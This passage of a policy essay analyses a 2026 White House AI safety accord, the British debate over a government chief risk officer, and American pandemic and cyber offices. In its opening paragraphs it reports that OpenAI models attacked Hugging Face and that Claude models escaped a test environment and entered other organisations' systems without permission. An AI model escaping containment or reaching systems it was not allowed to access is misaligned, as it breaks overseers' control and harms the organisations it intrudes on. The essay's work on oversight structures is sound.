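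Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the other signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of xAI, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. Sam Altman, who makes OpenAI's final decisions on releases unless he delegates them, did not sign. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon were at the lunch, but their companies did not join.

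The signatories had reason to want to look responsible. OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face in July, and Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models escaped a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta had also disclosed a testing incident.

Each company agreed to put four layers of control in place:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. These cover hacking, biological and chemical threats, and models that get into other systems in unintended ways.
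2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board that oversees the controls, receives reports from the teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The companies will also meet regularly to agree on standards. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord states that it may later make sense to turn these steps into law, and it commits the companies to them whether or not that happens.

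### No legal force, and five deadlines

The accord is not legally enforceable, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's self-policing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms for companies as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

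A public promise can still have legal consequences. The Federal Trade Commission often acts against companies that mislead consumers about their practices, and shareholders can sue a listed company over false statements. But when Trump named the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he listed the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball notes that he left out the Federal Trade Commission.

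Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company will therefore choose and presumably pay its own auditor, and the auditors will have no common test to apply. Accounting firms have the same conflict of interest, but they must follow published standards, and a regulator inspects their work.

At first the accord also had no timetable. The companies agreed to one on 3 December 2026, when they met the federal task force on AI. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out the five commitments:

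| Deadline | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Hired an external auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a plan and timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, if possible |

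The last commitment is the least firm. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes the White House as saying the companies "will aim to" have the committee meet by then. Stan observes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. An auditor who starts on December 31 will have little to tell the directors a month later, so the first board reviews will probably depend on what the companies' own staff report.

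These dates are still useful because outsiders can't check most of the promises in the twelve frameworks, but anyone can check in January, for example, whether Meta has an auditor.

### The accord and the three lines

The accord's four layers look a lot like the three lines model with a board on top, but the fit is loose.

| Layer of the accord | Nearest part of the three lines model | What the accord leaves open |
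|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | First line: the managers who build and release models | Which manager owns the risk |
| Internal team | Second line: the specialists who monitor and challenge them | Whether the team is independent of research, and which executive is in charge of it |
| External auditor | Outside the three lines, though it does part of the third line's work | How much the auditor may see, and whether anyone outside the company reads the findings |
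| Board committee | The board, above all three lines | How often it meets, and whether it can stop a model |

Companies do not have to set up an internal audit department, although the text mentions reports from internal auditors. In the SaferAI study, seven of the twelve companies had frameworks with no commitment to have internal auditors working on AI. An outside firm that visits once a year is a poor substitute for auditors who work in the building and can drop in on a testing team.

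The accord also does not require any executive to take charge. The internal team could report to the head of research, whose models it is supposed to check. The European code rules out that arrangement for its monitor. Five of the six signatories head their companies, but they signed on behalf of those companies, so their signatures do not clearly make them personally answerable. The accord does not set out what any of them would have to explain, or to whom, if a control failed.

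The board committee is the most promising layer of oversight, because American banks with more active and experienced committees tended to have lower risk. Its power depends on who controls the company. At Meta, Zuckerberg has a majority of the shareholder votes, so the directors who are meant to oversee him need his support to keep their seats.

The Hugging Face breach is a good test of the accord because it is the kind of event that led to the accord. Duball cites a *New York Times* report that OpenAI ignored staff concerns about the security of its models months before the attack. According to the report, executives pressed for faster testing, which then went ahead without adequate security checks. The accord would have helped in one way, because its controls cover models in training as well as in use, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group mainly reviewed models before release. A team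 assigned to check the controls might have noticed that some were missing.

It is harder to see who would have stopped the test. OpenAI already had a board safety committee with the power to block releases. Under the accord, staff could have told the internal team, which could have told the committee at its next meeting. But nobody would have had a duty to halt the work in the meantime, and no executive would have had to explain why it continued. OpenAI itself is now the defendant in a class action over the breach.

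None of the American or European rules gives strong answers to the five questions about accountability:

| Question | European code | California and New York | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | A function that at least one top executive must perform | Nobody; the company describes its own process | A team and a board committee, but no executive |
| To whom do they report? | Those providing assurance report to the board or a similar body; the code does not specify the monitor's superior | The company decides | The team and the auditors report to the board committee |
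| What can they stop? | Not specified | The company decides | Not specified |
| Who can remove them? | The company | The company | The company |
| What happens if they fail? | The company can be fined up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The company can be fined up to $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeat violations in New York | No penalty |

### Should companies choose their own structure?

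Trump's case for self-policing is that frontier models are very complex and outsiders would find it hard to examine them. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the result as a light regulatory approach. A better argument for self-policing is that nobody knows yet which structure works. Anthropic gives one officer a veto, OpenAI separates advice from decisions, and G42 uses a committee. If a law had imposed one of these structures on every company in 2024, we would have lost the chance to compare them.

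The SaferAI study offers some support for this view. The best score on 24 of the 65 criteria came from a company outside the five that the researchers counted as leading developers, so good ideas also come from outside that group. Even the European code, the strictest of these rules, allows different structures.

But people can learn from an experiment only if they can see the results. Google DeepMind removed the names of its councils without a public explanation, and OpenAI has not published what its advisers recommended about its Astra model. Ignorance about AI is also a weaker excuse in governance than in other parts of risk management, because governance can borrow the most from other industries. A legislature could let each company choose its own structure and still require it to tell the regulator which executive owns each risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and G42 could all comply without reorganising.

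### Should executives be personally liable?

The case for personal liability starts with how little fines affect a large company or its executives. A $1 million penalty is negligible for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and its shareholders pay it while the executive who rushed the launch keeps the bonus. Alex Pascal, who directs a technology research centre at Harvard, told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the risks. He did not call for fines on individuals, but his reasoning also supports them, because executives with their own money at stake have a reason to refuse a launch date that leaves no time for tests. British bank regulators can already fine and ban individual managers on this principle.

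A reasonable-steps test would judge executives by what they did, not by whether the model turned out to be safe. That answers most of the usual objection to penalizing them, which is that it would be unfair to punish people for misjudging a danger that nobody understands. Two other objections are more serious. Under SB 53, the developer writes the framework it can be fined for breaking, so fining executives as well would give those who approve the framework even more reason to keep it vague. The company might also reimburse executives for their fines, which would remove the personal penalty. British rules forbid financial firms to do this, and an AI law would need a similar ban.

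Personal liability therefore has to wait for clear duties that the company did not write for itself, such as running particular tests before release or reporting a break-in within a fixed number of days. Europe has begun to write such duties, while the American states have mostly stopped at reporting deadlines. Until more of these duties exist, it would be hard to fine an individual fairly. Naming the responsible individual doesn't have to wait, because it at least lets a regulator call that person and ask what happened.

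## The proposal for a British government chief risk officer

After Covid-19, three parliamentary committees asked the British government to appoint a chief risk officer or an equivalent, but it still has not done so. The debate over the proposal is the fullest public argument about whether a government should centralise its handling of risk, because supporters published detailed designs and two senior officials told Parliament why they objected.

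### Ord's design

*Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach to UK Risk* (Ord, 2021) applies the three lines model to the whole British government. Ord worries most about existential catastrophes, disasters from which humanity would never recover. He puts the chance of such a catastrophe in the next hundred years at about one in six, and attributes more than half of that risk to AI that does not share human goals. These are rough personal estimates, but the proposal would still make sense if they were much lower.

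Departments would continue to manage risks, with help from eight new risk ownership units of two to six civil servants each. The AI unit would be in the business ministry and the biosecurity unit in the health ministry. The other six would cover extreme climate change, defence and cybersecurity, the electricity grid, research, the government's own methods for managing risk, and international work.

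A chief risk officer would be the "single point of accountability" for extreme risks across government. The officer could assign each risk to a minister, hold that minister to account for dealing with it, and check whether departments' plans were good enough. Ord wanted the officer to be very senior and to have vocal support from politicians and the Cabinet Secretary, who heads the civil service.

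Outside government, an independent National Extreme Risks Institute with a staff of 13 would audit and advise. The officer would report both to the Cabinet Secretary and to an oversight committee chaired by the head of the Institute. Ord took this reporting arrangement from companies, but it gives the head of the Institute an awkward mix of jobs. The officer's duties include carrying out the Institute's recommendations, so the Institute would partly be auditing its own advice.

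The scheme would have cost £8.26 million a year, about half of it a fund for the officer's first improvements. The AI unit would have had three staff. *Three lines of defence*, Ord's version for the House of Lords, gave the officer's job to a new Deputy National Security Adviser with an office of 11 people. Under a similar proposal in Australia, a national chief risk officer would report to the prime minister more directly than Ord's officer would.

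### Two other designs

The House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee's *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021) recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a Government Chief Risk Officer. The Office would be a public body at arm's length from ministers. It would set standards for departments, audit them against those standards and publish its own analysis of how well prepared the country was. Ministers would sign off annual reports on the audits and lay them before Parliament for debate.

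The Lords gave the Office two jobs that Ord had kept separate, setting standards and auditing departments against them. If the Office set a weak standard and a department met it, the Office's own auditors would have little reason to object. *Extreme Risks and the UK National Resilience Strategy*, from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), treats a clear division between the chief risk officer and the independent reviewers as fundamental.

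In 2022 the Institute for Government, a think tank, proposed a middle course without a chief risk officer in *Managing extreme risks*. Departments would still manage risks day to day, and permanent secretaries, the officials who run departments, would be explicitly responsible for contingency plans. A stronger Cabinet Office unit would assess departments and hold them to account. A powerful minister would chair a new cabinet committee for risks that cross departments, and the government would consider setting up an outside body to give expert advice and scrutiny.

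| Question | Ord's chief risk officer | The Lords committee's Office | The Institute for Government's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is named? | One officer for all extreme risks, and a minister for each risk | One officer, at the head of an independent body | Each permanent secretary, and the minister who chairs the committee |
| To whom do they report? | The Cabinet Secretary and an outside oversight committee | Parliament receives the audits; the officer's superior is not specified | Permanent secretaries to their own ministers, with a check by the Cabinet Office |
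| What can they stop? | Nothing, but the officer can assign risks to ministers | Nothing; it sets standards and audits | Nothing beyond what departments can already stop |
| Who can remove them? | Not specified | Not specified; without its own act of Parliament, ministers could probably abolish the body | The prime minister can change the committee and the Cabinet Office unit at will |
| What happens if they fail? | No stated penalty | No stated penalty, though Parliament could criticise them | No new penalty; permanent secretaries already face questions in Parliament |

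### Risks that fall between departments

Supporters of centralisation point first to how the lead department model performed in the pandemic. The health ministry was responsible for pandemics, and Charlotte Pickles, who ran the think tank Reform, told the Lords committee that the education ministry had no specific policy for one. The Institute for Government found that departments had failed to plan for closing schools or supporting the economy. The Ministry of Defence ran an exercise on Covid-19 and Brexit together and found that departments might be planning alone, unaware of how much they would need each other.

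The Civil Contingencies Secretariat, the Cabinet Office team for emergencies, could encourage departments to work together and settle disagreements, but it could not compel them to plan, and nobody formally audited whether they were ready. Its director, Roger Hargreaves, told the Lords that its approach was "carrot rather than stick".

The evidence for this argument is strong, but it supports giving enforcement powers to someone at the centre of government, not necessarily a chief risk officer. The Institute for Government would give these powers to the existing Cabinet Office unit. That would be quicker to set up, but the unit would be part of the same government whose plans it was criticising.

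Ord's proposal would let the officer assign a risk to a minister, which matters especially for frontier risks. In the invented case of the model and the pathogen, several ministries could each leave the problem to another. An officer with Ord's powers could have decided which minister was responsible before the company rang. The Lords' auditors could only have reported that nobody had decided. The Institute for Government's cabinet committee could also decide, as long as its ministers agreed or the chair could overrule them.

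### A two-year horizon

In 2019 officials cut the period covered by the National Security Risk Assessment, the government's main list of dangers, from five years to two. Hilton, in *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, argued that this left out new technologies and other risks that were unlikely soon but more likely later. He drew on interviews with a dozen civil servants. He was not a detached witness, because he had worked for Lord Rees on the campaign to set up the Lords committee, which Rees later joined.

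The assessment also left out any risk judged less likely than 1 in 100,000, which makes sense only if officials can estimate the likelihood, and for a new technology they often can't. It scored the harm from each risk out of five, and gave a five to every event with more than 1,000 deaths. Each step up the scale was roughly five times as deadly as the one before. If the scale had continued this way, a six would have begun at about 5,000 deaths, a seven at 25,000 and an eight at 125,000. Britain had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023, so the pandemic would have been an eight. In the last public risk register before the pandemic, the government had said that a new infectious disease might kill up to 100 people.

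Hilton wanted an independent chief risk officer to oversee the assessment because politicians and civil servants both think in the short term. Two other witnesses, David Spiegelhalter and Alexandra Freeman of Cambridge University, told the Lords that a government has little to gain from preparing for any one disaster, because it probably won't happen during that government's term and voters may see the preparation as waste.

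The government later lengthened the horizon without appointing a chief risk officer, which weakens Hilton's case somewhat. In its 2022 reply to the Lords, it agreed to look up to five years ahead for some risks but kept two years for many malicious ones because it thought longer forecasts were too uncertain. A better argument for an independent officer is that the 2019 cut passed with little public fuss, and someone whose job was to object might have stopped it or at least made ministers defend it.

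### Who could stand up to the Treasury?

Research cited by the Lords committee estimated that reducing the risk of disasters saves about four times what it costs. But the Treasury's rules for judging projects give less weight to benefits the further off they are. Sir Oliver Letwin, a former Cabinet Office minister with responsibility for resilience, wanted an independent body with powers set out in law. He told the committee that neither a minister nor a ministry would solve the problem, because the minister would never have the rank to make the chancellor and the prime minister spend money on something that was not happening.

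An official has even less rank than a minister, but Ord's officer would assign work to ministers and hold them to account. Because British ministers answer to the prime minister and Parliament, the officer could win a dispute with one only with the prime minister's support, which is presumably why Ord insisted on vocal political backing. An independent body can instead put pressure on the government by publishing embarrassing findings, and an annual debate in Parliament would give it a regular occasion to do so. The Lords committee also wanted the Office's list of needed capabilities to set a spending target, which would have made the list harder for the Treasury to ignore.

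Letwin's own career is evidence against his view of ministers. The Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy's *UK Resilience* (2023) records testimony from Lord Harris, who chairs the National Preparedness Commission, an outside group that promotes resilience. Harris named Letwin and David Lidington as two ministers who were senior enough to make other departments act and who did so. A minister can therefore be effective, but the effect may end when that minister leaves. In July 2019, less than a year before the first lockdown, the government suspended the ministerial sub-committee that dealt with threats and hazards.

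### The comparison with companies

Meg Hillier, who chaired the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee, saw "real institutional resistance" to a government chief risk officer, according to *Perm secs push back at proposals for government chief risk officer* (Dunton, 2022). She asked why the civil service resisted a post that every major company had. The government already had a chief medical officer and a chief scientific adviser.

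Alex Chisholm, the permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office, replied that a bank faces many risks but they are all financial. That is not quite true, as TSB's failed move to a new computer system showed, but a bank's risks do have more in common than a flood and a terrorist attack do.

A more serious problem with the comparison is that a government has no board. The studies of American banks linked better results to risk officers who reported to the board and to boards with active risk committees. Ord intended his oversight committee to fill the board's role. But unlike a bank's board, which can dismiss the chief executive, this committee could not remove a minister or even a permanent secretary. It would do little more than give the officer an independent body to complain to, though that would be useful.

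### "Somebody else's problem"

Chisholm's main objection was that a chief risk officer might lead people in departments to think, "I don't need to worry about risk, it's somebody else's problem". Sir Chris Wormald, who then ran the health ministry, said that making someone else accountable for all his risks would be "tremendously convenient" for him, but wrong.

A few months later the Government Actuary's Department's *Should the UK have a Chief Risk Officer* (2022) gave the standard reply that the officer would not manage any risks. That duty would stay with each department's accounting officer, normally the permanent secretary, who answers to Parliament for how the department uses public money. This is how the three lines model is supposed to work. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records that even a member of the Lords committee told the House that risk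 ultimately belongs to the chief executive or accounting officer.

The reply works well for the Lords' design, in which the officer sets standards and carries out audits. It works less well for Ord's, which gave the officer "overall responsibility for risk management across Government" and made that person the single point of accountability. A permanent secretary in trouble could quote those words in their own defence. The Public Accounts Committee's version was also open to the objection, because the committee wanted someone to "proactively manage" the resolution of problems that cross departments. Anyone reviving the idea would do better to promise a single point of oversight than a single point of accountability.

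Chisholm's argument also assumes that departments were already worrying about risk, and the pandemic suggests that many were not. The education ministry had no pandemic policy, even though there was no chief risk officer to leave the problem to. It could leave it to the health ministry, because the lead department model also lets people decide that a risk is somebody else's. Chisholm and Wormald were right about this danger but wrong to treat it as unique to a central officer. They also ran two of the departments that the officer would have checked. That doesn't refute them, but it is a reason to want evidence as well as their opinion. Neither seems to have offered an example of a chief risk officer who made managers careless.

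### One officer for 130 risks

Chisholm said that the National Risk Register covered about 130 types of risk and that no one person could be an authority on all of them. Wormald doubted that anyone could do the job for a government that covers 40 per cent of the economy. Hillier suggested that Wormald simply couldn't think of a suitable person. Wormald conceded that this was "a pertinent point", but said that the scale was far beyond anything in the private sector.

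A risk officer does not need to be an authority on every subject, because an intelligent outsider can ask whether a plan exists, when the department last tested it, and whether the people who would carry it out have read it. Such questions would have exposed the gap in education, but not a well-rehearsed plan designed for the wrong disease. The health ministry had a full strategy for pandemic influenza, but Hilton notes that it did not discuss lockdowns. Noticing that omission would have required knowledge of epidemics.

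The officials' objection is stronger when it is based on staff numbers. Ord's proposed office of 11 people would have had to cover 130 risks, or about 12 each, although the Cabinet Office's existing risk team would also have reported to the office's head. The office would have relied on the eight units and the 13 people at the Institute for detailed knowledge. It might have been able to examine a few extreme risks closely each year, but not all 130.

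Both officials also worried that departments would lose expertise. Chisholm did not want to weaken "the chains of responsibility and expertise". The two sides agree more than they seemed to in the committee room. All three designs keep departments responsible for the risks, and Hilton, who wanted a chief risk officer, called it a strength that the centre does not plan for everything. The remaining worry is that a prestigious central office would recruit the best specialists away from the departments that need them.

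When a risk is new, departments may have little expertise for a central office to take away. Ord proposed starting the business ministry's AI unit with a head and two coordinators. A central office could hardly have taken many AI specialists from such a department, and it might have been the first to notice that the department needed them.

### Was the old system already too centralised?

The Lords committee blamed the country's vulnerability partly on "centralised and opaque" risk assessment. If centralisation helped cause the problem, adding a central officer would seem likely to make it worse.

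The committee's evidence suggests that Whitehall centralised information about risks but gave the centre little power over departments. Officials in each department assessed their own risks, and the Civil Contingencies Secretariat compiled and standardised the results. Local emergency planners, businesses and charities struggled to get assessments of the risks they were supposed to prepare for. Some members of an expert group that checked the natural hazards lacked the security clearance to read everything. The committee read one classified version of the assessment and concluded that much of it did not need to be secret.

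The designs should be judged partly by how much they would make public, because secrecy hides mistakes. Hilton could show how badly the government had underestimated new diseases only because it had published the figure of 100 deaths. A chief risk officer who wrote confidential memos to the Cabinet Secretary would have more power over departments than the old secretariat but might be no easier for outsiders to correct. The Lords' Office would be easier to correct, since its audits would go to Parliament. The committee also wanted the government to publish the less secret version of the assessment by default, which would not require a new officer.

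### The government's formal answer

The UK Government's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) dealt with 30 recommendations. It accepted nine, agreed with the principle of 18, left one for a later review and refused two. The refusals concerned a legal duty on operators of vital infrastructure to publish continuity plans, and pay for volunteers who miss work in an emergency. On the structure of government, it answered as follows:

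| What the Lords committee wanted | The government's answer, March 2022 |
|---|---|
| A ministerial sub-committee for threats and hazards | Accepted; it had already set one up |
| An Office for Preparedness and Resilience under a chief risk officer | Agreed with the principle of stronger accountability; would consider both ideas after a review of crisis capabilities and the Covid-19 Inquiry |
| A spending target for resilience | Agreed with the principle of investing; promised further work |
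| Standards for departments' plans, and working groups for risks that cross departments | Agreed with the principle; said such groups already met, and that it had proposals for new standards |
| Audits of departments by the Office | Agreed with the principle; would test its own form of assurance |
| A yearly debate in Parliament on the risk assessment | Accepted |
| A joint committee of both Houses to scrutinise risk planning | Welcomed scrutiny from any such committee |
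| A new name for the Civil Contingencies Secretariat | Left to the review of crisis capabilities |

The government was firmest about meetings and debates, and vaguest about measures that would let an outsider judge a department. Its stated concern about the Office and the chief risk officer was the same as Chisholm's, that a change might unintentionally reduce the accountability of "those most responsible for managing risk".

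### What the government built instead

The new sub-committee belonged to the National Security Council, the group of ministers who deal with security, and a senior Cabinet Office minister chaired it when it discussed resilience. The Treasury's Risk Centre of Excellence took on training risk specialists and planned to have a head of the risk management profession by April 2022. Chisholm had told the Public Accounts Committee that he wanted a similar role, with someone leading the profession and spreading good practice without taking responsibility away from departments.

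A Resilience Framework followed around the end of the year. The government also split the Civil Contingencies Secretariat in two, with one unit for immediate crises and a Resilience Directorate for longer-term preparation. Lord Butler, a member of the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, thought this sensible because urgent work tends to crowd out planning. Harris accepted the reasoning but warned that the two units might not learn from each other, and that splitting the same staff between two offices would not produce better results.

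The government's closest equivalent to a chief risk officer was its new head of resilience, Mary Jones. Harris admired Jones but criticised the post because it reported to both the deputy national security adviser and the head of strategy in the Cabinet Office, an arrangement that he said "never inspires confidence". He also doubted whether a director could make more senior officials in other departments take notice.

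Ord had also recommended two reporting lines, but one of his led outside the management of government, so the officer could bypass an obstructive superior. Both of Jones's led to officials inside it, so the second line did not make the officer more independent.

At the same hearing, James Ginns of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience called for an empowered person to oversee the work of the department responsible for a serious risk, such as a new pathogen. This person would sit outside the department, and independent experts accountable to Parliament would scrutinise both. The government had provided neither the overseer nor the experts. Hansard's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023) records that a peer asked in the Lords that January whether ministers had considered a statutory body like the Climate Change Committee, which advises on climate targets and reports to Parliament.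 Letwin had suggested the same model.

### The Covid-19 Inquiry

The government had said that it would wait for the Covid-19 Inquiry, chaired by Baroness Hallett. In its first report, in July 2024, the Inquiry criticised the preparedness system in similar terms to the Lords committee. NHS Providers (2024), which represents health service organisations, summarised the Inquiry's findings that the system was inefficient, lacked focus, had fundamental gaps and tended to work in silos. Coussins, a member of the House of Lords, later quoted the report's description of the structures for emergency planning as "labyrinthine in their complexity". The Inquiry concluded that better preparation might have avoided some of the deaths and financial cost.

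Hallett wanted fewer bodies with clearer jobs. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry Recommendations* called for each of the UK's four governments to have a single Cabinet-level committee, or its equivalent, for emergencies that affect the whole system. The health minister would sit on it. This proposal would centralise power, but in a group of ministers.

The other main proposal was a single independent statutory body for preparedness, which Hallett introduced as the most important of the ten recommendations in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 1 Report*. It would advise governments and make recommendations about their plans, according to Civil Service World's *Covid Inquiry calls for 'fundamental reform' to civil emergency planning*. Like the Lords' Office, it could not overrule a department, but it would have the advantage that only Parliament could abolish it. However, no individual would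 be answerable as a chief risk officer would be, and the body would face no obvious penalty if it gave a department a clean report shortly before a disaster.

The government replied in January 2025. *Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) reported that ministers broadly agreed with the proposals but avoided several, including the statutory body. They did set up the single Cabinet committee. They also said they had brought more outside challenge into the national risk assessment and designed a programme of emergency exercises. A Resilience Action Plan followed that July.

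Ministers defended the lead department model by raising the same worry about blurred accountability that officials had raised about the proposed chief risk officer three years earlier. This is a fair argument against moving departments' duties to the centre of government, but a weak one against an independent auditor, who would not take over any of those duties. So far, ministers have been much more willing to create committees that they chair than a body that could publish criticism of them.

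### The position in 2026

The House of Lords set up another committee on national resilience in January 2026, chaired by Coussins. In November the committee reported that the government was "complacent" and the country underprepared for several emergencies at once. Its main structural proposals were a Cabinet minister responsible only for resilience, a chief resilience officer at permanent secretary rank, and an annual statement to Parliament by the prime minister (Raj, 2026, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*). The committee wanted the minister in post within six months because the present arrangements lacked "seniority", according to LBC's *UK 'seriously underprepared' for emergencies and threats such as cyberattacks*.

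The 2021 committee had considered a resilience minister and decided that this would not be enough. The new committee seems to answer Letwin's objection with the prime minister's annual statement, since a prime minister who must defend the country's readiness in public has a reason to support the minister against the Treasury. This might work, but the ministers whom Harris praised had influence partly because they were senior and had wider duties. A minister responsible only for resilience could be the most junior person in the Cabinet.

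The proposed chief resilience officer would be stronger than the 2023 post in one respect, because a permanent secretary can speak to the heads of other departments as an equal and a director cannot. But the officer would support the minister, and so would be badly placed to audit that minister's work. On the five questions, the plan names two people and gives both rank, but it gives neither the power to stop anything. The prime minister could also dismiss the minister at any time.

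Others want an outside check. In a Lords debate in July 2026, a speaker called for an arm's-length body "marking the Government's homework" and reporting to Parliament every year, as Westminster Brief's *Defence Readiness Bill* records. The government has introduced five chief resilience officers, but they work in local emergency planning and have no authority over Whitehall (UK Government, 2026).

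The Cabinet Office said in November that it would review the new committee's recommendations. It defended its record by citing more than £1 billion of investment in pandemic security and a large home defence exercise planned for 2027, according to London Loves Business' *'Britain is dangerously exposed'*.

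## American pandemic and cyber offices close to the president

British ministers have declined to create a statutory body for preparedness, but the US Congress has created two offices of roughly this kind, one for pandemics and one for cyber security. Both are in the Executive Office of the President, whose staff serve the president directly. Congress acted after the first Trump administration eliminated two White House posts in 2018, one through a merger and the other by abolishing it outright. The new laws have kept both offices in existence, but the pandemic office had no staff for about a year.

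### The pandemic directorate and the merger of 2018

The National Security Council (NSC) is the president's forum for security policy, and its White House staff work in directorates. In 2016, after the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, the Obama administration created a separate directorate for global health security and biodefence. The directorate's senior director worked under the national security adviser, so there was at least one person between the director and the president. No law required the directorate, so the next president could rearrange it.

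In May 2018, a month after John Bolton became national security adviser, the head of the directorate, Rear Admiral Timothy Ziemer, left the White House. Bolton then merged the directorate with the ones for arms control and for terrorism involving weapons of mass destruction. Some of the health specialists stayed, but no senior director worked only on pandemics and biodefence any longer.

The merger became controversial when Covid-19 arrived. Beth Cameron, the directorate's first head, argued in the *Washington Post* in March 2020 that the White House had no clear structure for leading the response and had lost valuable time. Tim Morrison, who had run the merged directorate for a year, replied in the same newspaper a few days later that nobody had dissolved the office. He said the NSC staff had grown far too large, the three subjects overlapped, and the specialists were more effective together.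 Bolton said the team had helped handle an Ebola outbreak in central Africa in 2018 and 2019. Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious disease expert, told Congress that he would not necessarily call the change a mistake, but that it would be nice if the office still existed.

The two sides agree on most of the facts but disagree about whether it matters that the senior official in charge of pandemics also has to think about nuclear weapons. Events in early 2020 partly support Cameron's view. Trump had the health secretary lead a coronavirus task force in late January and gave the job to the vice president a month later, which suggests that nobody had settled beforehand who would lead. But a separate directorate might not have settled it either, and Trump might not have listened to its head. One of the worst early failures, the shortage of working tests, began in the health agencies.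 Cameron and Morrison were also defending their own time in the job. The White House probably lost a useful advocate for preparedness in the merger, but there is no good way to estimate how much harm that did.

President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021, and Cameron returned to run it. Biden needed only an executive order to do this, and a later president could have undone it just as easily.

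### A pandemic office created by law

Congress tried to make the arrangement more permanent in December 2022, when it created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR). The office opened in July 2023 and took over the work of the White House teams for Covid-19 and mpox, according to AABB (2023), an association for blood and cell therapies. The office's first director, Paul Friedrichs, was a retired major general who had been running the restored NSC directorate.

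The U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy* gives the director much more direct access to the president than the head of the old directorate had. The president appoints the director without a Senate vote. The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic policy and a member of the NSC. The director also coordinates the work of departments, helps clarify their roles, oversees exercises, and is supposed to ensure the government acts on the lessons.

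The director has few ways to make anyone cooperate. The office can give departments "strategic direction", but the law sets no penalty for ignoring it. The law allows other agencies to share information with the director but does not require them to. The director can hire up to 25 employees and use consultants, but can borrow staff from a department only if its head agrees.

To check on the office, Congress requires the director to report every two years to the president and two congressional committees on biological threats and the government's readiness. A separate report on threats over the next five years goes to the president and, as far as practicable, to the public.

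### Empty for about a year

Until Trump returned to office in January 2025, OPPR coordinated the bird flu response and held regular meetings where agencies shared their plans. Goodman's CNN report *As bird flu continues to spread* puts its staff at about 20, while NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* gives a peak of 15 in 2024. The counts may differ because one includes borrowed staff.

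Malone News' *Dismantling by Attrition (Part 3)*, a partisan commentary, quotes Trump calling the office an "expensive solution to something that won't work" during the 2024 campaign. It also quotes the law professor Lawrence Gostin, who said that a president cannot dismantle an agency that Congress has set up. Trump did not need to dismantle the office, because the Biden appointees left and the administration did not replace them.

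In February 2025 there were reports that the White House had chosen Gerald Parker, a biosecurity expert and former head of an army research institute, to lead the office. Infectious disease specialists were relieved, according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns*. NOTUS describes Parker as the office's appointed leader, but Think Global Health reported that the office had been without a director since the inauguration. Parker resigned in 2025, and by the middle of the year the office was empty.

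Nobody seems to have filled the post again until early July 2026. By then the United States had had a record measles outbreak and a cruise-ship outbreak of hantavirus, and Ebola was spreading in the Democratic Republic of Congo. The administration brought in Sara Brenner, on loan from the health department, to lead OPPR. Rachel Idowu, an epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola outbreak, returned to the NSC as its director for biological response. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable, but one former official said that nobody could run the office alone.

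The White House said that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were handling pandemic work together, in partnership with the agencies. This is a reasonable way to divide the work, but it does not specify who decides when the councils or agencies disagree. A former official told NOTUS that sometimes "somebody needs to break the tie and say who's in charge". Congress had created the pandemic office partly to do this.

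It is hard to measure what the country lost while OPPR was empty. The office had written a playbook for responding to outbreaks, which went to the NSC when the staff left, and it is unclear how much officials have used it. A more concrete example is the delay in rules for gain-of-function research, experiments that could make a pathogen more dangerous. Trump ordered new rules in 2025, with deadlines of up to 180 days, but the White House science office had still not released them about a year later. A former official blamed constant turnover among the staff who work on the subject, which is plausible, though fully staffed offices also miss deadlines.

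However, *Comparing U.S. Ebola Outbreak Response Capabilities and Practices Over Time* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, found that the United States provided money for the Congo outbreak at least as fast as in earlier Ebola outbreaks. The effects of the changes in leadership and organisation were still unknown. An administration can therefore fund a response quickly without a staffed pandemic office, although money is probably the easiest part for senior officials to organise.

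The law required a report every two years, with the first due in late June 2024. The next was due in late June 2026, days before Brenner's appointment. The requirement still applied, but the office had no one to write the report.

On 30 November the administration made Brenner acting head of the Food and Drug Administration, according to CBS News' *Trump administration names Dr. Sara Brenner, an RFK Jr. ally*. The announcement left it unclear whether she would keep her pandemic job. If she does, the pandemic office's only known official will also run one of the country's largest health regulators.

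### From cyber coordinator to National Cyber Director

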